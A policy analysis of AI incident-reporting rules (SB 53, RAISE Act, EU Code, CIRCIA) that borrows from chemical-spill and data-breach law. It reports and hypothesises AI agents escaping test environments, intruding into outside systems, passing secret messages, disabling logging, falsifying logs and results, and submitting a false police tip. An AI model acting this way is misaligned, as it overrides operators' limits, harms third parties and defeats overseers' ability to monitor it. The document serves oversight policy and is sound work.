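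The time an agent goes undetected should not determine whether a company has to report an incident. A long intrusion suggests weak monitoring, but a duration threshold would penalize developers that search their old logs and find incidents that lasted for months, since those that never look would have nothing to report. A short intrusion can also be serious, as the thousands of actions against Hugging Face within hours showed, and agents that falsify logs can make an intrusion look shorter than it was. A long duration could reasonably make a report more urgent.

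The remaining candidate is the number of safeguards an agent bypassed. This is the closest equivalent to the leaning tank, because it can reveal danger before the agent affects anything outside. But a company with fewer safeguards has fewer bypasses to report. OpenAI had switched off its models' cyber filters for the test that led to the breach, so the models had none to bypass. Users also persuade chatbots to bypass their filters so often that counting every case would overwhelm the reporting system. A more useful measure would be the number of independent barriers that remained between the agent and the outside world when the developer stopped it.

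Companies exploit gaps of this kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites research on state breach-notification laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Car manufacturers similarly exploited federal requirements that did not make clear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. Some denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

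EPA's method suggests a partial defence: rating an event on several scales and using the most serious rating. A developer that gave its agents administrator rights from the start would gain little if unauthorised entry also triggered a report. SB 53's deception category, by contrast, requires a report only when all of its conditions hold. Following the rule for unknown mixtures, a developer whose logs are too poor to show what an agent did on an outside system should report as though the agent had used all the access it had.

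It also matters that Congress set a very low limit first and EPA then raised it for particular substances as evidence came in. California began with a high threshold that Cal OES has no power to lower. Starting at a middle level can also be defensible under uncertainty. When EPA lacked the data to set individual limits for some radioactive substances, it gave them a limit of one curie, the middle of seven levels, because 91% of those it had examined individually belonged at that level or higher.

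### Near misses

The usual argument for collecting reports of near misses is that they are so common. Wei and Heim make this argument in a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The paper reviews incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It divides an incident into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A misconfigured test environment is a hazard. Running an agent in it creates a situation. If the agent escapes but does no damage, that is a near miss.

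Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. If near misses and harm events have the same causes, an organisation that waits for injuries misses most of the evidence about those causes.

These numbers only weakly support a rule about AI. In the hospital study, harmless incidents outnumber those with major harm by more than 80 to one, but they outnumber incidents with any harm by only about four to one. The ratio depends on what counts as harm, and neither figure is close to 300. The percentages also cover only the incidents that staff chose to report, which may not be representative of all incidents. Even a stable ratio would not show that frequent small failures and rare disasters share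 causes. For example, a hospital could eliminate every minor medication error and remain just as exposed to a fire. Wei and Heim say only that AI near misses may be valuable if AI incidents follow similar proportions.

A better argument, which needs no ratio, is that engineers need to learn the same thing from an agent's escape from a test environment whether it lands on an empty server or in a hospital's network. Where it lands may be a matter of luck. GovAI's September brief describes an attempt by AI agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project, meaning software that anyone may inspect and reuse. If the project's volunteers reject such code, nobody is harmed, but the AI developer's controls have failed just as badly as if the volunteers had accepted it.

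GovAI's proposal to include events during training, evaluation and internal use would change more in practice than SB 53's existing scope suggests. SB 53 already applies inside companies, but its injury requirement excludes most events there because testing a model rarely exposes anyone to injury. GovAI also proposes independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, so someone would first have to rank them by seriousness.

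Mandatory near-miss reporting, which GovAI also recommends, would go against common practice. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, while mandates usually cover severe harm. They also report a consensus that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses. But voluntary systems depend heavily on goodwill. The aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, whereas only 23 of some 800 US railroads joined a similar scheme. Wei and Heim selected industries with robust reporting systems, so their study is better evidence of what such systems look like than of how often they succeed.

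A carrier can be required to report a near miss such as a damaged cargo tank because an inspector can see the damage. A workable compromise for AI could be to require developers to report failures that leave a trace, such as a disabled monitor or an unauthorised login, and let them report ambiguous behaviour voluntarily.

### The triggers in New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's AI Act both define incidents mainly by their outcomes. The table uses Fischer and Presta's finding that New York's definition is essentially the same as California's.

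| Rule | What triggers a report | An escape that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially California's four categories: injury after unauthorised access to model weights, a catastrophic risk that materialises, injury from loss of control, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Covered if it meets the deception test or causes catastrophic property damage |
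| EU AI Act | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | Covered if it has one of the other listed effects |
| European Commission guidance, not binding | Cybersecurity breaches also count as serious incidents | Covered if it breaches security |

The EU's list is wider, because an AI agent that disrupts a power grid can trigger a report without hurting anyone. Only the Commission's guidance has anything close to a containment test. Wei and Heim call the EU definition "somewhat ambiguous".

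If California alone adopted a broader trigger, developers would face different definitions in California and New York. In US cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and they argue that such fragmentation makes it harder to combine the data and learn from it. The problem would be smaller if the broader rule included everything in the narrower one, because a company could then sort its incidents once by the stricter test.

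### A two-tier threshold

The transport rules can serve as a template for AI incident reporting. Severe or continuing events would require an urgent notice, and a wider set of events would require only a written report after the developer had investigated.

An urgent notice would be due if:

- an AI system's actions killed someone or put them in hospital;
- an agent disrupted a hospital, utility or emergency service for an hour or more;
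- an agent entered an outside system without the owner's permission and either gained administrator rights or might still be active there;
- the developer judged that some other event needed the government's immediate attention.

A written report would be due for each of these, and also if:

- an agent entered an outside system without permission, however briefly;
- an agent left its permitted environment, or disabled or falsified its monitoring, even if it reached nothing outside;
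- a failure left only one working barrier between an agent and outside systems.

Attempts that the first barrier stopped would not need individual reports. Nor would failures confined to the task itself, such as a fake screenshot.

Three invented events serve as examples. In the first, a developer is testing an agent's programming skills. The agent finds a leaked password, enters a ferry company's booking system and creates an administrator account. The developer's engineers discover this in the evening and cannot tell whether other copies of the agent are still logged in. No passenger notices anything. The developer must send an urgent notice on two grounds, because the agent created an administrator account and because the intrusion may not be over. Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer would probably not have to report anything unless the agent had also deceived it in the way the act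 describes.

In the next case, a company's own staff ask an agent to tidy up some internal software. Logging slows the job down, so the agent switches it off for 40 minutes. The network controls hold, and the agent reaches no outside system. As with the dented tanker, the company must file a written report, because a safeguard failed and nobody could see what the agent was doing while logging was off. An emergency agency doesn't need to act right away, but other developers would benefit from knowing that their agents might do the same. SB 53 would cover this event only if switching off logging counted as deception and also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, which seems unlikely.

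The last event is a week-long test in which an agent tries 3,000 times to open a connection to the internet. The firewall blocks every attempt, and the agent submits a made-up result. The developer does not have to file an individual report. If attempt 3,001 had succeeded and the agent had reached only an error page, the developer would have had to file a written report for a single harmless connection. A threshold that people can apply in a hurry will have a cutoff that can look arbitrary, like the one between 99 and 100 pounds of acrylonitrile.

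The scheme still depends on developers to notice events and describe them honestly. The third ground for an urgent notice could also give a company a reason to decide too quickly that an intrusion is over. Independent evidence from the owners of outside systems would reveal some of these problems. But nobody outside the company could detect a failure like the 40 minutes without logs.

### Would broader reporting bury the agency?

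EPA said it adjusted the one-pound reporting limits to concentrate on the releases most likely to pose a threat, and to spare companies and emergency staff the work of making and answering reports about the rest. More exemptions from reporting were added over the decades, and they now cover certain releases of nitrogen oxides into the air and emissions from animal waste on farms.

Companies also have reasons to report more than they must. The ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, notes that companies are advised to report releases below the limit so that nobody can later accuse them of concealment. Failing to report can bring severe civil penalties and possibly criminal ones. The Los Angeles Fire Department advises, "If in doubt, report the release." Large AI developers also face penalties for not reporting, so they would probably do the same, at least once the threshold was clear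 enough for them to fear failing to report an incident that met it.

It is much harder to say how many chemical reports are unnecessary and how many spills go unreported. Cal OES's *Spill Release Reporting* links to yearly files of the spills that callers have reported to its warning centre since 1993. These files show that the agency can run a broad reporting system for decades, but they don't include spills that nobody reported. Measuring those requires a second source. Aviation researchers have done this for wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, estimating that 91% reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's study. For AI, the logs of companies whose systems agents had entered could provide a similar check.

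A reported release also doesn't always need a response. EPA officials decide case by case whether to act, and a false alarm may take little more than a telephone call. SB 53 is less flexible because it requires Cal OES to review every report a developer submits. If the Legislature added a second tier, it could let the agency review written reports in batches to keep its specialists free for urgent notices.

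An excess of reports would probably come from each company's many test runs, since few companies train models above SB 53's computing threshold. Chemical law handles similar repetition with a separate procedure for continuous releases, which are routine or stable in quantity and rate. The plant initially reports such a release by telephone and in writing, follows up a year later, and afterwards calls only if the release rises above its normal range or its source or composition changes. Cal OES says the purpose is to reduce unnecessary notifications.

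An AI developer could do the same with blocked attempts. It might report that its agents try to reach forbidden addresses in about 40 of every 10,000 tasks, and then report again only if the rate rose significantly. A new model would count as a new source and need a new baseline, even if the rate stayed the same, because a more capable model might succeed where the old one failed. The arrangement should cover only attempts that a barrier stopped, because if agents entered other people's systems every week, the regularity would be a reason for more scrutiny.

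## When the clock starts and how long it runs

Urgent notices and written reports both need a deadline with a defined starting point. The starting point can matter more than the number of days, as a false murder tip showed in the summer of 2026.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The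 department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before the company knew about it. If SB 53 had covered the incident, its 15-day limit would have expired on 13 October, six days after Anthropic told the police. A limit of 72 hours from discovery would have required notice by 1 October, and a 24-hour limit by 29 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but even the 24-hour limit would have shortened it by only eight days, because each of these clocks would have started at discovery.

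Detection was slow in other cases too. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the 20 visa applications dated from May and that Anthropic also found it in late September. Another delay lasted at least six months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and on 30 July disclosed three intrusions into outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, from January.

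A company can be slow to detect an incident and still respond quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks. After an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026, it contained the problem within 90 minutes.

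### Occurrence, detection, belief and confirmation

Suppose an agent enters a clinic's scheduling system on a Monday. On Wednesday the developer's monitoring software raises an alert, which nobody reads until Thursday morning. By Thursday evening an engineer has traced the address in the alert to the clinic and thinks the agent probably got in. The clinic's logs confirm it the following Tuesday.

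A 72-hour limit expires on one of four days here, depending on when the clock starts. If it runs from the occurrence, it expires on Thursday, the day someone first reads the alert. If it runs from the alert, it expires on Saturday. If it runs from the engineer's reasonable belief, it expires on Sunday evening. If it runs from confirmation, it expires on Friday of the second week, eleven days after the agent got in.

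Starting the clock when an incident occurs is fair only if the person who must report it is certain to know about it. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) does this for ransom payments, since a company always knows when it has paid. For most AI incidents, the deadline could pass before anyone noticed the incident. If the clock started at the first alert, a developer with sensitive monitoring would have to report many false alarms, while one with poor monitoring would have few alerts to start the clock. Starting it at confirmation would let a company delay its report by investigating slowly.

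Reasonable belief is the most practical of the four, and CIRCIA uses it for cyber incidents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes close to it. Its clock starts when an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach, which the European Data Protection Board interprets as having a reasonable degree of certainty that personal data has been compromised. The board allows a short investigation before the clock starts. A regulator can later use emails and alert records to check when a company formed its belief, although the two may still disagree about when suspicion became belief.

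SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define discovery. A developer might discover on 1 March that a model has falsified its logs, and conclude on 20 March that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that it did not discover a *critical safety* incident until 20 March, while the Attorney General could argue that the developer had known all the relevant facts since 1 March. The act gives no clear way to settle this, and the gap between the two dates could be long for the deception category.

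The act's 24-hour rule applies when a developer learns that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But in three of the four categories, an event becomes a critical safety incident only after harm has occurred. If an escaped agent were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, but had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer in the way the fourth category requires, the wording would not clearly require a warning. The Legislature almost certainly did not intend this. It could fix the problem by applying the 24-hour rule to any event that poses such a risk, whether or not the event is already a critical safety incident.

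### Rules that reach slow detection

American health privacy law partly addresses slow detection. Under the federal breach rule for hospitals and insurers, the clock starts on the first day an organisation knew of a breach or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". It must then tell the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. A hospital therefore cannot postpone the deadline by failing to check its access logs.

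Under this rule, the argument over the Philadelphia tip would be about what Anthropic should have noticed in July. A simple check for forms sent to police and government websites might have caught the tip the same night. But a broader search can involve an enormous number of records. After finding the January intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed those. A court would have trouble deciding how much of this a diligent company should do every week. The standard would be easier to apply if the law also specified what developers must monitor, as OpenAI proposed in August.

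An outside tester may also notice an incident before the developer does. All four intrusions in Anthropic's assessment happened during evaluations built by one partner company. The GDPR requires a contractor that handles personal data to tell its client about a breach without undue delay. But SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report, so a testing company that noticed an escape first could wait to report it until its contract required disclosure.

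An easier improvement is to have the reporting form record when the developer discovered the incident. SB 53 requires the form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. From the required items alone, Cal OES cannot tell how long the developer took to notice the incident or whether it filed the report within 15 days of discovery.

### What data-breach law requires

A data-breach law typically applies when an unauthorised person acquires personal information that could be used for fraud. In California this includes a name with a Social Security number, driving licence number or medical record, and an email address with its password. A reasonable belief that someone has taken the data is enough, even without evidence of misuse, so this is another threshold based on loss of containment.

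Encrypted data is usually exempt because a thief cannot read it. California's exemption does not apply if the thief also takes the key. An equivalent exemption for AI would cover model weights stolen in encrypted form, and it would need the same exception.

The time limits have become shorter and more specific. California's original law required notice "without unreasonable delay". Since January 2026, companies have had 30 calendar days from discovery to tell affected residents, though they may take longer to accommodate a police investigation or to determine the scope of the breach and restore their systems. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also send the Attorney General a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying residents. New York has had a 30-day limit since December 2024, while Texas allows 60 days. Many states still set no specific number of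 days.

The GDPR sets different thresholds for reporting a data breach to the regulator and telling the people affected. An organisation must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must give reasons for any delay beyond 72 hours, and it may supply the details in phases. It must tell the people affected "without undue delay", but only if the risk to them is high. The regulator therefore hears about many more breaches than the public does, and usually sooner. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and limiting reports to the regulator to high-risk breaches, partly to reduce the burden on companies.

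### Whether breach notification works

American states adopted data breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, made this comparison using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the paper, with data to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

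This benefit is modest and imperfectly measured. Complaints count only the victims who notice a theft and report it. Breach notices may prompt more victims to do both, in which case the true reduction would be larger than measured. The study also cannot show whether identity theft fell because people froze their credit or because companies improved their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending breach notices. The second explanation would be more encouraging for AI, since outsiders can often do little to protect themselves from somebody else's agent.

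Later studies had mixed results. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, examined breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017 and found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft only slightly. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not. Basic requirements to notify consumers had small effects. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reported identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches seemed to increase it by about 4%.

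Kesari's results support having a public agency receive the reports, as California does, and leaving out trivial events. But states that require notice to a regulator may also enforce their laws more vigorously, which would explain some of the difference. An attorney general can also sue over a breach, whereas Cal OES cannot impose penalties. The 10% figure should not be used as a forecast for AI.

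Notice fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that arrive too often, might explain why broad laws did worse, but the survey evidence for it is unclear. RAND researchers surveyed 2,038 American adults in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016). About 26% remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year, and 62% of people who were offered free credit monitoring accepted it. That acceptance rate suggests most of them were not fatigued, though anyone who threw the letter away unread probably would not have remembered receiving it.

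In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) avoided the memory problem by looking up 413 participants' email addresses in a database of known breaches and showing each person up to three that had exposed their data. Participants had not known about 74% of these breaches. Many may never have received a notice, because an exposed email address alone often does not trigger the duty to notify, though participants may also have ignored notices they did receive. Neither study shows that people tire of notices. A security team at a hospital or a bank also differs from a household because someone there is paid to read warnings.

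### The federal cyber reporting law

Once CISA's final rule under CIRCIA takes effect, a covered company will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, counted from when it reasonably believes the incident occurred. It will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, even if the attack behind the payment was not a substantial incident. The company must then send supplemental reports promptly whenever it learns substantial new information, until it tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident.

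Under CISA's proposed rule of April 2024, an incident was substantial if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a company's systems, seriously affected the safety of its operations, or disrupted its business. Unauthorised access through a cloud provider, another outside supplier or a compromised product also counted. CISA estimated that the rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. If reporting had begun in 2026 as planned, that would have averaged around 26,000 reports a year, or about 70 a day.

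The law would not fix the problem with SB 53's threshold, because it requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If an AI agent disrupted a water utility, the utility would have to report. The developer might never have to, unless its own systems had also suffered a substantial incident. The utility might not know that the intruder was an AI agent, just as Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. Victims' reports would still help, because they could reach the government while the developer was unaware of the incident, as Anthropic was for 72 days.

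CISA has taken much longer to finish the rule than Congress allowed. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the agency had missed its statutory deadline and that a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security had disrupted its schedule. *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), on the company blog of Paubox, reported that CISA sent the final rule there on 1 October. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, described the White House review as a last opportunity for companies to comment. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November. The review cannot change the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines, because the act itself sets them,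 but it can still change who must report and which incidents count.

Some of the delay comes from the number of rules already in place. One incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own clock and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, Federal News Network reported in *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

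### The deadlines compared

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is the only rule below that varies the deadline for a first report by type of harm.

| Rule | Time limit | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days; later amendments are optional | The developer discovers the incident | Cal OES |
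| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it (wording of the 2025 bill) | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
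| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm. Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| GDPR | 72 hours where feasible; details may follow in phases | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | Data protection regulator |
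| CIRCIA, once the final rule takes effect | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment; prompt supplements | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred; the moment of payment | CISA |

The start of New York's 72-hour limit may be less settled than its length. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law, her office described the limit as running from "determining that an incident occurred", which sounds closer to confirmation than to reasonable belief. In the clinic example, the difference would be five days.

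The European Code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid. These deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency than of gravity, because a disruption may spread or continue while the authorities wait. SB 53 makes a similar distinction with its 24-hour rule, but it allows 15 days for everything else, including an intrusion that might still be under way.

The Code's clock also depends on attribution. In July, Hugging Face knew it had suffered an intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. The five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have started only when OpenAI made that link. This is reasonable, since a developer cannot report an incident it does not know it caused. But victims then need a way to ask developers whether an intruder was theirs.

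The White House has asked for faster disclosure than any of these rules require. On 9 October its task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not explain in the statement how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also did not say when the clock starts for "immediately". Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October about applications it had found in late September, and there is no published definition for judging whether that was too late.

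### Telling the organisations affected

SB 53 does not require a developer whose model has entered someone else's system to tell the system's owner. The developer could comply by reporting to Cal OES on the fifteenth day while the owner knew nothing. Data-breach laws require notice to people whose personal information was taken, but they would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who lost no data.

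Federal guidance goes further but is voluntary. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator set, including implicit ones. The Philadelphia tip plausibly qualifies, even though no instruction forbade using the form. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. He has a point about timing, because victims can't rely on a voluntary practice when a developer is slow.

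Private notice should come before publication. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left the organisations' names out of its public report at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Publicly naming an organisation early could attract other attackers before it has fixed the flaw.

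A workable rule would give the developer 24 hours to contact a system's owner, starting when the developer reasonably believes that its agent entered the system without permission or submitted false information to it. The developer would have to do this even if the incident was not serious enough to report to Cal OES. To limit the number of notices, the rule would not apply to agents that only visited public web pages. If an incident involved thousands of systems, the developer would have to start with those the agent had changed or might still be able to access.

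### A staged report on the Philadelphia tip

Letting developers report in stages eases the conflict between speed and accuracy. Chemical companies already do this, telephoning first and sending a written report later. In the case of the tip, a staged rule could have required Anthropic to report at three points after it found the transcript on 28 September.

By 29 September, 24 hours after discovery, it could have known the exact words of the tip, the page, the time and the model, all of which would normally be in the transcript. Its own records would not have shown whether detectives had acted on the tip, but the police could have checked that on their side, where the spam flag was. One telephone call between them would have given each side the information it lacked and established that the tip had probably done no harm. Cal OES would have had no reason to act that day.

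By 1 October, at 72 hours, engineers could have checked whether the same process was still running and made a first search for other forms. Any total would have been provisional, so the developer should state which records it has searched, to keep readers from taking "we found no others" as proof that none existed. The tip and the visa applications also had different causes. In the visa case a practice form had failed to load, whereas the model that sent the tip was working on real websites from the start. An early report might still have grouped them, because in both cases a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Cal OES would have had to treat any cause given at this stage as a guess.

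The 15-day limit would have fallen on 13 October. Anthropic publicly disclosed the gap in its instructions on 9 October, eleven days after discovery, so a first explanation of the cause was feasible within the limit. A company could reasonably need longer to explain why the tip went unnoticed for 72 days and to test a repair.

The tip is an easy case because the event was long over when Anthropic found it. During a live intrusion, the first notice might contain little more than an address, a contact number and a warning that agents could still be inside. It is still worth sending to the owner, who can disconnect the system, and to Cal OES if the system belongs to a hospital or a utility. Penalizing honest mistakes in it would encourage developers to wait until they were certain.

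Developers should have to correct their reports when they learn more. Anthropic disclosed its fourth intrusion 41 days after the first three, beyond a 15-day limit. Under SB 53, a developer who learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", so a company could send Cal OES an incomplete count on day 15 and leave it uncorrected. Replacing "may" with "shall", and requiring an update every four weeks until the developer closes the case, would bring California into line with the European Code.

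## What a report should contain and how incidents are classified

Requiring developers to update their reports would achieve little under SB 53 as it stands, because the first report needs to contain very few facts.

### California's four items

SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

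Suppose a developer reports that on 4 March it lost control of a model during internal use and that one person was injured. The report contains all four items the act requires, but an analyst at Cal OES would still not know which model it was, whether it was still running, how the person was hurt, which safeguard had failed, or whether another company using the same software should worry. A conscientious developer might include these details in the statement, but the act does not require them.

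The act lists what the form must include and does not forbid other content, so Cal OES could probably add questions without waiting for the Legislature. It is less clear whether a developer would be breaking the law by leaving those questions blank.

Members of the public use the same mechanism, but two of the items suit them poorly. Someone who has received threatening messages from an AI agent can give a date and describe what happened, but probably will not know whether the developer was using the model internally. They also should not have to argue that the event meets a legal definition.

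### What carriers and European developers report

A carrier files a written report on PHMSA's Form F 5800.1 within 30 days of a chemical spill. It enters the time and place, the material, the quantity released and the phase of transport, such as loading or transit. It then uses three codes to record which part of the packaging failed, how it failed and why. For a leaking drum, the codes might show that the closure leaked because it was loose. The form also covers deaths, injuries, evacuations, road closures and costs. The carrier counts deaths from the hazardous material separately from other deaths, so a driver killed in the collision itself does not make the cargo look more dangerous. The report ends with a narrative of the events and any suggestions for preventing a repeat.

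The EU's Code of Practice requires more information about causes. Developers that follow it report the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. If they do not yet have some of this information, they must say so in the report, so that readers can tell "none" from "not known".

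| Subject | SB 53 | Hazardous-materials form | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One date | Date and time | Start and end dates |
| What was involved | Whether the incident was linked to internal use | Material, quantity and packaging | The model and the evidence of its role |
| Failure and cause | Not required | Codes for part, manner and cause, plus a narrative | Chain of events and root-cause analysis |
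| Harm | Only as needed to show that the incident qualifies | Deaths, injuries, evacuations, closures and costs | The harm and the people or groups affected |
| Response | Not required | Action taken and suggested prevention | Action taken or planned, and advice to the authorities |

The Code's main weakness is that most of its answers are free text, which is hard to count. Three companies could report the same kind of failure as a misconfigured sandbox, an overly permissive outbound rule, and unexpected model connectivity. An analyst who searched for "sandbox" would find only the first. If each company had also ticked a box for "network restriction did not block access", the analyst would find all three and could check how many happened during testing. Of SB 53's four items, only the date and the internal-use question can be counted without interpreting text. An annual report based on those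 two could give little more than the number of incidents per month and the share that involved internal use.

Codes work only for failures that the form's designer anticipated. Few designers would have included a box for agents leaving one another secret messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. A form therefore also needs a narrative field and an "other" box, and someone has to read the entries and add a new code when the same kind of failure recurs. The old codes should stay in use so that figures from different years remain comparable.

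### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Counting incidents also depends on agreeing what an incident is, and federal definitions have changed quickly. In 2024 CISA ran an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts. SecurityWeek reported that it focused on events that endangered the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems the AI enabled or created, or the information on them. The AI system was thus mainly the victim. By May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) was listing other roles for it, such as a deceiver that helps an attacker write more convincing phishing messages.

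The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which calls advanced AI "super intelligence", covers cases where the AI system causes the trouble. A control incident is significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits, where "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. The breach of Hugging Face was both, since OpenAI's agents left their test environment and then compromised another company's systems. The guidance also gives examples of control incidents that need not involve a cybersecurity incident, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

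The exclusion of adversaries matters most with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. If an agent transfers money because someone planted text on a web page telling it to, the guidance classes the transfer as an instructed action, not as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to actions by a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, makes a similar distinction in its training material, which groups user error and unauthorised decisions as unintentional, and backdoors and poisoned training data as intentional.

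Engineers need to know whether a model acted on its own, which is a control incident, or followed an attacker's instructions, because the remedies differ. A developer may have to change how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle, or protect it from hostile text. A bank that lost money needs the same help either way. In the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident occurred, so a system that accepted only control incidents would force developers to determine the cause before they could report. The form should accept both kinds and include a field for who directed the action, with "not yet known" as an option.

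The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. If an agent escapes its test environment and lands on an empty server, safety researchers in most industries would call that a near miss because it hurt nobody. Under the federal definition, it is a control incident because the controls failed. A federal near miss happens before the controls fail, for example when an engineer finds an open route to the internet an hour before a test begins. If Cal OES and a federal agency used different definitions of a near miss, their combined total would be meaningless.

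The agencies' press release and guidance describe control incidents slightly differently. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The guidance does not require such an impact, and it refers to the limits an operator set, which may differ from what a user intended. A developer that relied on the press release could fail to report an agent that disabled its own monitoring but did nothing else. Reporting forms should use the guidance's wording.

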